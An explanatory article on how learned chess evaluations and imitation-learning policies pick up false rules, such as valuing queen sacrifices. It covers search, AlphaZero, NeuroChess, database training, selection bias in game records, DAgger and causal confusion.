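# How chess engines and other game-playing programs are led into giving up material for nothing

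## How does a program learn what a chess position is worth?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Most strong engines now judge positions with a neural network that learned from examples, while older engines used rules that programmers wrote by hand. A known weakness of learning from examples is that a program can pick up a rule that holds only in those examples. In the standard illustration, a program studies grandmaster games, finds that players who gave up the queen usually won, and starts giving up its own queen for nothing.

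Engines also lose pieces for reasons other than a false rule. An opponent may look for positions that a program misjudges and steer the game towards them. An engine that is winning easily may give up a piece because it can still win without it. People often confuse these cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of chess and of how an engine picks its moves.

### Piece values and sacrifices

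White and Black take turns moving, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. The pieces and pawns a side still has are called its material. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. The king has no point value because losing it loses the game. These values aren't part of the rules. They are rough averages for quiet positions, in which no capture is about to change the count, and a piece's real worth depends on where it stands.

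A sacrifice gives up material for some other gain. It is sound if it keeps or improves the result the player can get against best play, and unsound if it worsens that result. By this definition, even a pointless rook sacrifice is sound if the player was so far ahead that the win remains.

The following position allows a sound sacrifice. Letters a to h name the columns from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from White's side. White has the king on g1, queen on e5, rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has the king on g8, queen on a2, rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Each side has 17 points of material, and White is to move.

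1. White's queen goes to e8 and attacks the king along the back row. The king cannot step to f8 or h8, because the queen covers both squares, and its own pawns fill the squares in front of it. No black piece can reach f8 to block. The only legal reply is for the rook on d8 to take the queen.
2. White's rook runs up the column from e1 and takes the rook on e8, again attacking the king. It covers f8 and h8 just as the queen did. Black's queen on a2 can reach neither e8 nor f8. This is checkmate.

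White finishes four points behind on the price list and has won the game.

If Black's queen is on a4 instead and nothing else changes, the count is still 17 each. White plays the queen to e8, Black's rook takes it, and White's rook takes that rook. This time Black's queen can take the rook along the open diagonal from a4 to e8. That leaves White with a king and three pawns against a king, a queen and three pawns, which is hopeless. Not recapturing with the rook is no better, because White is then a queen down. Moving the pawn from h2 to h3 at the start would have kept the game roughly level, so the sacrifice was unsound. A two-square difference in where Black's queen stands turns the sacrifice from a forced win into a blunder without changing the piece count.

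### Policy, value function and search

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a program uses to choose a move in each position. It may output a single move or a probability for every legal move. The value function, or evaluation, estimates how likely a position is to be won, often on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing.

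The value of a position depends on how the game is played from there. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) writes this value as $V^{\pi}(s)$, the expected result from position $s$ if policy $\pi$ picks the moves. A grandmaster can win from a position where a beginner would lose. Strictly speaking, an evaluation learned from one group's games therefore estimates the results that group would get.

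Neither search nor evaluation is enough alone. Chess has about $10^{47}$ positions, so no program can search to the end of every line. An evaluation is fast but static, and it misses what the next capture will do. In the classical design the program searches to some depth, stops, and applies the evaluation to the positions it has reached. For decades that evaluation was a weighted sum,

$$h(s) = c_1 f_1(s) + c_2 f_2(s) + \dots + c_n f_n(s),$$

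where each $f$ measures some feature of the position, such as material, the freedom of the pieces to move or the safety of the king, and each $c$ is the weight that programmers gave it. Material carried the most weight.

The winning sacrifice above shows how evaluation and search depend on each other. If an engine that counts only piece values looks one move ahead, to the queen's arrival on e8, the count is level. Two moves ahead, Black has taken the queen and White is nine points behind, so an engine that stopped there would reject the winning move. Three moves ahead, the game has ended in checkmate, so the engine doesn't need to estimate the position's value. Engines reduce this problem by following captures through to a quiet position before they evaluate, a procedure called quiescence search.

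### Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax search assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. It tries each available move, then each reply, and so on to a chosen depth, where it evaluates the resulting positions. It then passes the values back up, keeping the highest where the engine is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. A typical middlegame position offers about 35 moves, so searching four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 1.5 million end positions. Engines reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch that provably cannot change the result, and with rougher shortcuts that search unpromising moves less deeply.

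Plaat illustrates the method with a small tree in which the engine has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The last column below adds a plain average for comparison.

| Engine's move | Value after each reply | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 4 |

Minimax picks B, which guarantees 2. A program that averaged over the replies would pick C, and a competent opponent would limit it to 1.

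Monte Carlo tree search averages over replies, but gives some more weight than others. It builds its tree in repeated passes called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, using a score to choose a move at every step. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position, estimates its value, and includes the estimate in the running average of every position along the path. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most.

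Early versions estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, uses a neural network for this instead. The network takes in a position and returns both a probability for each move, which is a policy, and a single number for the expected result, which is a value. In the version of the rule that Plaat gives for programs of this family, the score of move $a$ in position $s$ is

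$$\frac{w_a}{n_a} + C\,\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

The first term is the move's average result so far, where $w_a$ is the sum of its results and $n_a$ is its number of visits. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network's policy $\pi$ rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The total number of visits to the position is $n$, and the constant $C$ sets how much the search explores.

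On the opponent's turn, the search scores moves from the opponent's side, so it visits the most damaging reply more and more often. If 90 of 100 visits to move C in the table go to the reply worth 1, and the other two replies get five each, C's average drops from 4 to 1.45. With an earlier form of the rule, which did not use the network, the average provably converges to the minimax value given enough simulations.

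The number of simulations a search needs depends on the policy. Suppose the network gives an ordinary move a probability of 0.5 and a queen sacrifice 0.01. Suppose also that the ordinary move keeps averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an untried move counts as zero. The search then first tries the sacrifice after about 3,100 simulations if $C$ is 1, or about 210 if $C$ is 5. These numbers are invented, but a real search can also never try a move that the policy rates very low, whether it is the engine's own best move or the opponent's best reply.

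The two methods also handle errors in the evaluation differently. Minimax takes maximums and minimums, so a single badly misjudged position can carry its value up the tree and decide the move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets such errors cancel out over a large part of the tree. This holds for errors that fall in both directions, but if the network overrates every position of a certain kind, and the whole branch consists of such positions, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

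### Where the examples come from

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a set of examples. For the value function, each example is a position and the result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1) of the game it came from. AlphaZero's training reduces the squared difference $(z - v)^2$ between that result and the network's estimate $v$. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between a hundred positions, 80 of which led to wins and 20 to losses. The single estimate with the smallest total squared difference is the average result, 0.6. In this sense, a learned evaluation summarizes how games with similar-looking positions turned out, but the calculation does not include the reasons for those results.

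Records of human games are the oldest large supply of training data. A programmer can train a policy to copy the recorded moves, which is called behavioural cloning, train a value function on the recorded results, or do both. The record is fixed, so if no player in it tried a certain move, the program cannot try the move and find out what would have happened. Somebody also has to choose which games to include. According to Silver and colleagues, DeepChess learned from a database of expert games that its makers had filtered to leave out capture moves and drawn games.

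Playing against a fixed opponent removes part of that limit. The program now chooses its own moves, so a bad move can lose it a game, and that loss can enter the training data. But if this particular opponent never punishes a mistake, the results make the mistake look like a good or harmless move.

In self-play the program plays both sides. AlphaZero began with random numbers in its network and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It chose each training move after 800 simulations of tree search. It then adjusted the network to bring the value closer to the results of these games and the policy closer to the search's choices, which are usually better than the network's first guess. The improved network played the next games, and chess training took 44 million games in all. Plaat compares the process to a school curriculum, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and the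 problems get harder as the learner improves.

Self-play also has a limit, because both players favour the same moves. If the policy drops an opening early in training, later games seldom contain it, and the program has little chance to correct its evaluation of the positions that follow. Plaat warns of tunnel vision in programs that learn only from their current policy's actions. To counter this, AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and had the program sometimes play moves other than its top choice during training. Both measures widen the range of positions in the games, mostly by adding ones a few unusual moves away from normal play.

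### What the examples leave out

The training distribution is the collection of positions and opponents that a program met in training, together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter as much as the list. Training in effect minimises

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big(\text{error at } s\big)^2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the examples that show position $s$. A position that never occurs adds nothing to this sum. A kind of position that makes up one example in a million adds next to nothing, and the network can be entirely wrong about it at almost no cost.

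AlphaZero's chess training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion in total, while $10^{47}$ positions exist. This gap is less serious than it sounds because most legal positions would never arise between competent players, and a network can apply what it has learned to positions that resemble its examples, which a table cannot do. The problem is positions that resemble the examples on the surface but differ in what decides the game, as the two queen sacrifices do.

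The usual checks do not catch this. Developers test the network on games held back from training, but those games come from the same players as the rest and share their habits and gaps. Matches against other engines test a wider range of positions, but only those that the engines happen to play into. In practice, a learned evaluation is untested outside its training distribution until somebody plays a different kind of game against it. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. It can arise by accident, or an opponent can cause it on purpose. A program's exploitability is how much a perfectly prepared opponent could gain against it.

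Search can correct some of the network's mistakes. If a few moves lead from a strange position to checkmate or to a familiar position, the engine can evaluate the strange position correctly even though the network misjudges it. Search doesn't help when the network still misjudges the positions at the limit of the search's depth, or when the policy gives the decisive reply so low a probability that the search never tries it.

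## Did a program trained on grandmaster games really throw away its queen?

People usually credit the story of the queen-sacrificing program to Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). In the story, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, built the program with a few colleagues in the early 1980s. No report by the people who built it has turned up, so for now this is a second-hand anecdote. A related fault is well documented in NeuroChess, a program from the mid-1990s that learned partly from grandmaster games. It brought its queen into the middle of the board far too early, but it did not learn to give the queen away.

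### The story about Donald Michie's program

According to Lifeclub's *Deep Thinking Summary and Review*, a web summary of the book, Michie's group fed a computer millions of moves from grandmaster games. The computer became a strong player, but now and then it suddenly sacrificed its queen for no visible reason. Lifeclub's explanation is that the computer had learned to associate queen sacrifices with victory but had missed the many conditions that make them work.

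In another version of the story, the program gives up its queen at the first chance. A program that does this has probably learned something false about queen sacrifices in general, whereas one that plays well and occasionally loses its queen may only have failed to look far enough ahead. Such lapses were common at the time. Lifeclub notes that even the good programs of the late 1970s made occasional errors that lost the game.

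The anecdote comes without a recorded game. Even one would help to decide between these explanations, because anyone could now check the sacrifice with a modern engine. Also missing are the program's name, the names of Michie's colleagues and any description of the grandmaster games. It is unclear whether the program copied moves or learned to evaluate positions, and how far it searched. There is also no account of how the researchers traced the lost queens to the training games, although that link is why people repeat the story.

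A brief search found no report by Michie's group, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Michie held the chair of machine intelligence at Edinburgh from 1967 to 1985 and published a great deal. *On Machine Intelligence* (Michie, 1986) surveys twenty-five years of his group's research and is an obvious place for a historian to start.

The details in Lifeclub's summary may not be reliable. It says that Michie's noughts-and-crosses experiment of 1960 gave a computer many examples of moves. That experiment was MENACE, which Jay Scott's list of *historical interest items* in game learning also dates to around 1960. MENACE was a collection of matchboxes filled with coloured beads, and it learned from the results of its own games. Michie added beads for moves that had led to a win and removed beads for moves that had led to a loss. The mistake may be Lifeclub's and not Kasparov's, but it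 is about what the program learned from, and the queen story depends on that.

Stories about chess machines also change as people retell them, and Kasparov complains about this. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) recounts one story he corrected. In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, a bug caused the computer to make a strange rook move. The writer Nate Silver claimed that Kasparov thought the move showed very deep calculation and never recovered his composure. Kasparov replies that he dismissed it as the kind of inexplicable move that computers make when they are lost. He played in that game, but he took no part in Michie's experiment, and his book appeared more than thirty years after it.

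### What Michie published about learning chess

The chess learning that Michie documented in this period dealt with much smaller problems than a whole game. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to classify chess positions in one difficult task: minimax search, looking up the answer in a stored table, and using a decision tree. The tree was a chain of questions about the position, which a program had constructed automatically.

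| Method | Time (thousandths of a second) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The decision tree was the fastest of the three and needed little more memory than search, but it only classified positions and did not play chess. The result shows that Michie had the interest and some of the tools for the experiment in the anecdote, but not whether he carried it out.

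He had also already made the anecdote's point that similar positions can be misleading. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he printed two positions in a 1977 paper, identical except for one pawn, to show why a program needs search.

At least one program of the 1980s did learn from grandmaster games. Scott's list includes 1988 source code that Andreas Nowatzyk used to tune the evaluation of Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, to fit grandmaster games. So the general method was workable by the end of the decade, though Michie had no involvement with Deep Thought.

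### How NeuroChess learned

In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), Sebastian Thrun described NeuroChess, a program meant to learn from the final results of games how to evaluate positions. He used the search from GNU Chess, a free chess program, and replaced its evaluation function with a neural network.

Thrun gave the network 175 hand-designed features of each position, supplied by the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner, rather than the bare board. He did so because a small change on a chessboard can cause a huge change in the position's value, which a smooth function such as a neural network handles badly. The features lose some information, because two different positions can share the same ones.

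To train the evaluation, Thrun used temporal-difference learning, in which each position's target comes from the program's own estimate of a later position. Suppose White is the side whose evaluation the network is learning. The target for the last position of a game is White's result, again from −1 to 1. For an earlier position $s_t$, the target is

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = \gamma \, V(s_{t+2}).$$

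Here $V$ is the network's current evaluation, and $s_{t+2}$ is the position two half-moves later, one by each side. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.98, so a win counts for slightly less the further away it is. Even if the network has learned perfectly that a game is won, the target is only about 0.67 twenty moves before the end and 0.45 forty moves before it.

At first, the rule gives only the final position of a game a meaningful target. Once the network has learned something about final positions, the positions just before them get better targets, and the improvement spreads towards the opening. Evaluating every position as zero would satisfy the rule everywhere except at the end of a game, so Thrun made the learning step for final positions twenty times larger. He also found that learning failed completely without the discount.

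A second network, the chess model $M$, supplied general knowledge of the game. Thrun trained it first, on 120,000 expert games, to predict the features of the position two half-moves ahead. He then used it to estimate which features mattered:

$$\frac{\partial V^{\text{target}}(s_t)}{\partial s_t} \approx \gamma \, \frac{\partial V(s_{t+2})}{\partial s_{t+2}} \cdot \frac{\partial M(s_t)}{\partial s_t}.$$

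The left side is the slope of the target, or how much the value should change if a feature of the present position changes slightly. The right side multiplies the effect of each later feature on the evaluation by the effect of each present feature on the later ones, both of which the networks can supply. Training then fitted the evaluation to these slopes as well as to the target values.

Thrun's example is a knight fork, in which an enemy knight attacks the king and queen together. The king has to move, so the queen is lost. An ordinary network needs many examples to learn that the queen's position relative to the knight matters and the number of weak pawns does not. With the chess model, a network can learn this from fewer examples. But the chess model was trained only on expert games, so it predicted that both sides would continue as experts do.

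In training, NeuroChess followed an expert game for a random number of moves and then finished the game by playing against itself. Thrun combined the two because a program learns very little from most possible chess positions, and one that starts by playing badly against itself mostly reaches those positions. The combination also let him vary how much of the training came from experts.

### The queen in the centre

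Thrun printed one full game between NeuroChess and GNU Chess, which he described as typical of NeuroChess's strengths and shortcomings. About 90% of the positions used to train this version came from expert play. Playing White, NeuroChess moved a pawn from e2 to e3, then brought its queen to f3 and, on the third move, to d5 in the middle of the board.

A queen on d5 at that stage is an easy target. Black's first knight had already gained time by attacking it on f3. On move 5 the other knight attacked it again from f6, and the queen had to move to d4. After six moves by each side, White had moved its queen three times and developed one other piece, a bishop, while Black had developed two knights and a bishop.

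Thrun explains in a footnote why the network brought its queen out early. When a grandmaster puts the queen in the centre, it is usually safe there, and in the expert database a central queen correlated with winning. The network therefore learned to value a central queen for its own sake, but it did not learn to choose the right moment to move the queen there, as the grandmasters had.

The network in this game was also unusually simple. It had no hidden units, the intermediate elements that let a neural network combine its inputs in complicated ways. It therefore ranked positions by what was in effect a weighted sum of features, like classical handwritten evaluations. A weighted sum gives a central queen the same bonus whether or not the enemy knights can chase it, unless another feature records the difference. The network learned the correlation from the expert games but had little capacity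 to learn exceptions to it.

The best evidence for Thrun's explanation is his report that the early queen moves disappeared when the program trained with more self-play. Training took drastically longer, because the program has to search for every move it plays against itself, while a recorded game already contains the moves. Thrun gives this result in one sentence, without figures, so we can't tell how much self-play was enough. Jay Scott's web page *NeuroChess* (2000), which draws on the paper and on a draft chapter of Thrun's thesis, adds that learning from self-play alone failed and that a mixture of self-play and grandmaster games worked best.

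The false rule about the queen does not explain all of the program's weak openings. Thrun expected any program of this kind to open poorly, because temporal-difference learning passes values backward from the end of the game and they reach the opening last. Scott was struck to see skilful manoeuvres and absurd moves in the same game. He suspected that the learning method could not capture everything a good player needs to know.

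NeuroChess also gave up a piece in the printed game. On move 51 it moved a knight to h6 with check, where a pawn took it. Thrun writes that the program sacrificed the knight "for no apparent reason". Replaying the moves shows that NeuroChess, playing White, had a queen, rook, knight and three pawns against a queen, rook and three pawns before the sacrifice, and that one of its pawns was on b7, one step from becoming a queen. It lost its extra knight but still made a new queen on move 63 and gave checkmate four moves later. The sacrifice may therefore be an example of an engine giving away material when it is winning anyway. Nothing in Thrun's paper connects it with the expert games.

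Contrary to the anecdote, Thrun concluded from this game and others that NeuroChess had learned to protect its pieces and to trade them. Search helps explain why it could misplace the queen and still avoid giving it away. In the printed game, both programs looked three half-moves ahead, and further when captures were in progress. That is deep enough to include the opponent taking the queen for nothing, and an evaluation that has learned the value of material will reject a move that allows this. The harm from an early queen move builds up over ten or fifteen moves, mostly beyond the search, as the opponent brings out pieces while attacking the queen. If the program in the anecdote used search at all, its evaluation must have rated positions without a queen as good, which is a much larger error than the one Thrun found.

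NeuroChess remained a weak player. The table shows its wins against GNU Chess when both programs searched to depth 2, with as many test games as training games.

| Games | Wins with the chess model | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 215 | 190 |
| 2,400 | 316 | 239 |

NeuroChess won about 13% of the 2,400 games with the chess model and 10% without it. When GNU Chess searched to depth 4 and NeuroChess stayed at depth 2, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games. These matches used a larger network, with 80 hidden units, and different features from the printed game. They measured the method's strength, but not how many games NeuroChess lost because of its early queen moves.

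### A program that learned only from database games

Henk Mannen and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University later dropped self-play altogether. In *Learning to play chess using TD(λ)-learning with database games*, they trained several evaluations only on the games of strong human players. They chose this method for its speed. A program can go through a recorded game in less than a second, and training one of their best evaluations took seven hours on an ordinary computer of the time.

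Their learning rule lets the final result reach early positions more directly than Thrun's did. The target for the last position is the result of the game. For every earlier position it is

$$V'(s_t) = \lambda V'(s_{t+1}) + (1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V'$ is a target and $V$ is the network's current estimate. If λ is 1, every position gets the final result as its target. If λ is 0, each position gets the estimate for the next one. Mannen and Wiering set λ to 0.9, so the actual result makes up about 35% of the target ten positions before the end, and the network's own estimates make up the rest.

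Mannen and Wiering trained seven evaluations on 50,000 games each and entered them in a tournament with the hand-written evaluation of a small open-source chess program. Every player searched two half-moves ahead, and further after a check or capture. The one whose evaluation used a single network often brought its queen into play too soon, much as NeuroChess had. They point to the queen's mobility, the number of squares it can reach, as the reason. A queen in the centre has high mobility, but the opponent can develop quickly by attacking it.

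Mannen and Wiering's best evaluation learned from the same kind of games but used three networks, one each for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame. It scored 51.5 points out of 70, compared with 42 for a single network with the same inputs. They attribute part of the gain to better placement of the pieces at each stage, and give early queen moves as their example. They did not count those moves, so this is a judgement from watching the games. If it is right, an evaluation that handles the opening separately may partly avoid learning the false rule, even when all its examples come from experts. Thrun instead got NeuroChess to stop bringing its queen out early by changing the training examples.

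In another experiment directly relevant to the queen sacrifice, Mannen and Wiering gave a network only five inputs, the differences between the two sides in queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. After 40,000 games, they checked what result it predicted from the starting position if one side had an extra piece, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Extra piece | Predicted result |
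|---|---|
| Queen | 1.135 |
| Rook | 0.569 |
| Bishop | 0.468 |
| Knight | 0.37 |
| Pawn | 0.196 |
| None | 0.005 |

The network valued the queen far above every other piece and even predicted a result better than a win. Mannen and Wiering suggest that it had too few examples to learn from. Strong players resign at once when they lose a queen for nothing, so positions with a whole extra queen seldom appear in the database.

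The database also contained the kind of game the anecdote depends on. Mannen and Wiering mention that a player sometimes gives up material and then delivers checkmate, so the side with more pieces loses. Training on those games pushed the network towards rating extra material as bad, but the other games outweighed them, and the network still learned that having a queen is good. However, it judged positions only by which pieces were on the board. A program that learned to score the act of giving up a queen would have far fewer examples, and most would come from players who had already seen that the sacrifice worked.

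## Why does a record of good games teach a bad rule?

Strong players usually give up the queen only when they think it will work, so the win rate after queen sacrifices in their games mostly reflects sacrifices that an expert had already checked. A program choosing its own move instead needs the win rate it would get by giving up its queen in the current position.

### Two win rates for the same move

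Statisticians write the win rate in the record as P(win | queen given up), where the bar means "among the cases in which". They write the number the program needs as P(win | do(give up queen)). The do() marks an intervention: somebody makes the move whether or not a grandmaster would have. The two numbers agree if players give up their queens at random, but they can differ widely if players choose when to do so.

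Some invented figures show how far a record of good games can mislead. Suppose the side to move could give up its queen in 100,000 positions from grandmaster games. In 500 of them the sacrifice is sound and wins 95% of the time. In the other 99,500 it is unsound and wins 2% of the time. Grandmasters play 400 of the sound sacrifices and, by misjudgement, 50 of the unsound ones. Across all 100,000 positions, whatever move they chose, they win 40% of the games.

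| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Sacrifices that grandmasters played | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Wins after those sacrifices | 380 | 1 | 381 |
| Wins if the queen went every time | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |

The recorded sacrifices won 381 games out of 450, or about 85%, more than twice the baseline of 40%. Giving up the queen in a random position from the list wins about 2.5% of the time. Both figures come from the same 95% and 2%, and only the weights differ:

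$$P(\text{win} \mid Q) = \sum_k P(k \mid Q)\,P(\text{win} \mid k, Q),$$

$$P(\text{win} \mid do(Q)) = \sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{win} \mid k, Q).$$

Here $Q$ means giving up the queen, and $k$ is the kind of position, sound or unsound. Sound positions account for 89% of the recorded sacrifices but only 0.5% of the opportunities to sacrifice.

Suppose a program learns from this record but cannot tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones. If it scores each type of move by its recorded win rate and plays the highest, it will give up its queen at the first chance, because 85% is higher than 40%. If it uses behavioural cloning instead, it will copy how often grandmasters make the move, which is 450 times in 100,000. With thirty opportunities in a game, it will make a sacrifice about once every seven games, nearly always a pointless one. The two versions of the story about Michie's program differ in the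 same way.

Whether a sacrifice is sound depends only on the position, but even a program that can see the whole board is safe only if it is extremely good at recognising soundness. Suppose a network recognises every sound sacrifice and mistakes only 5% of the unsound ones for sound. It accepts two or three of the 50 unsound sacrifices in the record, so the sacrifices it accepts there still win 94% of the time. Across all 100,000 positions, it accepts 4,975 unsound sacrifices along with the 500 sound ones, and the accepted sacrifices win only about 10% of the time. Testing the network on more grandmaster games wouldn't reveal the problem, because unsound sacrifices are just as rare in those games.

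The program can correct the figure by adding games in which it gives up its queen at random. If it adds $n$ such games, the win rate in the combined record is

$$\frac{381 + 0.02465\,n}{450 + n}.$$

The combined rate falls below 40% at about 540 games, of which the program wins about 13. From then on, giving up the queen looks worse than an average move. But the grandmaster games hold the rate up for a long time, and it takes about 4,500 random sacrifices to bring it down to 10%. The sacrifices must also be random, or at least careless. If the program gave up its queen only where a grandmaster would, the new games would repeat the old bias.

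### Karpov's queen sacrifices

The example assumes that strong players mostly sacrifice the queen where it works. Maharaj and Polson (2021) checked this for Anatoly Karpov, the twelfth world champion, in *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI*. They used the engine Stockfish 14 to judge whether each of his 16 known queen sacrifices was the best move available.

Maharaj and Polson write that more than 90% of Karpov's sacrifices were best moves, but their table marks only 13 of the 16, or 81%, that way. The other three lost 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points of evaluation. They call the unit a centipawn, or hundredth of a pawn, but their formula for turning an evaluation into a winning chance makes sense only if the unit is a whole pawn. By that formula, a loss of 2.1 from a level position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 23%, and Karpov lost the game in which he made the 2.1-point sacrifice. They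 also tested 16 of his rook and knight sacrifices, of which 14 were best moves and the other two lost only 0.1.

Eighty-one percent of Karpov's sacrifices were the best move, which is close to the 89% that were sound in the invented record, but the two measures are different. A second-best move can still keep the win, so more than 81% of Karpov's sacrifices may have been sound.

The study is limited as evidence about grandmasters in general because it covers only one player, and a cautious one. Maharaj and Polson contrast Karpov with Mikhail Tal, another world champion, who was famous for unsound sacrifices. A record full of Tal's games would include sacrifices that won only because his opponent made a mistake. A player's known sacrifices are also likely to be the memorable ones, which tend to be those that succeeded. Maharaj and Polson used only one engine to evaluate the sacrifices. They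 also did not count the positions in which Karpov could have given up his queen and chose not to, so their figures support the 89% in the example but provide no evidence about the 0.5%.

A seventeenth queen sacrifice appears in a footnote but not in the table. Karpov gave up his queen unsoundly against Judit Polgar and resigned at once. Counting that game lowers the share of queen sacrifices that were the best move to 13 in 17, or 76%.

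His resignation also illustrates a second bias. A program that learns to evaluate positions learns from every position in a game, so a long game counts for more than a short one. Players continue after a sound sacrifice until the attack succeeds, but the game may end within a move of an unsound one. Suppose ten positions follow each sound sacrifice in the invented record and only one follows each unsound sacrifice. The record then holds 4,000 positions after sound sacrifices and 50 after unsound ones. About 94% of these positions come from games that the player without the queen won, compared with 85% when each game counts once.

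Resignation also removes the most instructive part of the game, in which the opponent uses the extra queen to win. Mannen and Wiering suspected that their database, too, had too few examples of this kind of play.

### What happens after the first mistake

So far the program has misread the results of moves. A program that only copies experts' moves ignores results, but it has a related problem. It learns what experts do in the positions they reach, and after its first mistake it may be in a position they don't reach. It then has few examples to guide its next move, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the games it learned from. This is called distribution shift, and here the program's own play causes it.

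Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total penalty for the learned policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, where each step's penalty is between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same quantity for the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation drawn from the expert's play. $T$ is squared because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

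Take a game of 40 moves and an error rate of 1%. If mistakes had no effect on later moves, the policy would make 0.4 of them per game on average. The bound allows up to 16. It is a worst case, but not an empty one. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes in that example is

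$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 6.4 for the same 40 steps and 1% error rate, or sixteen times as many as 0.4.

To reduce the problem, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. Record the expert at work and train a policy to copy the recorded choices.
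2. Let the policy act for itself and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, return to step 2, and in the end keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game, where the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With plain copying, more expert laps didn't improve the driving, because the laps were nearly alike and never showed the expert recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

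A second test used *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario runs through a stage and jumps over obstacles. The expert was a planning program that could compute the exact effect of future actions. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its record contained no example of Mario standing right against one. The copying policy often got him stuck there and did not jump. Policies trained with DAgger learned to free him, because later rounds of data included that situation. Similarly, grandmaster games hardly ever show how to play on after giving up a queen for nothing.

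DAgger's guarantee depends on how far an expert could repair a mistake. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a kart that has drifted to one side, $u$ is small, because a good driver soon brings it back to the middle. In chess, suppose the cost counts the moves a player spends in a lost position. Even an expert can seldom save a game after losing the queen for nothing, so $u$ is nearly the number of moves left, and the bound again grows almost with the square of the length.

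DAgger can still lower the chance of the mistake itself, but it needs an expert who can judge new positions, which a database of old games can't do. An engine can replace the expert by labelling every legal move in a position.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can predict expert moves very well and still rely on the wrong part of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

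A grandmaster gives up the queen after calculating a win, so the sacrifice is partly a sign that someone has found a win. A program that gives up its queen without the calculation copies the sign but lacks the reason for it. The driving network makes a similar error with the brake light, though it mistakes the cause of the expert's braking, while the chess program mistakes the cause of the win. Both errors can arise from learning from a fixed record, and an intervention exposes them.

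De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. For each, they trained two policies with identical networks on the same expert demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the next one well. Both policies had almost no error on expert examples held back from training. But when they acted for themselves, the policy given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, it had lower error on the held-back examples but scored worse in play.

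They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and given only one of them the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back examples (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

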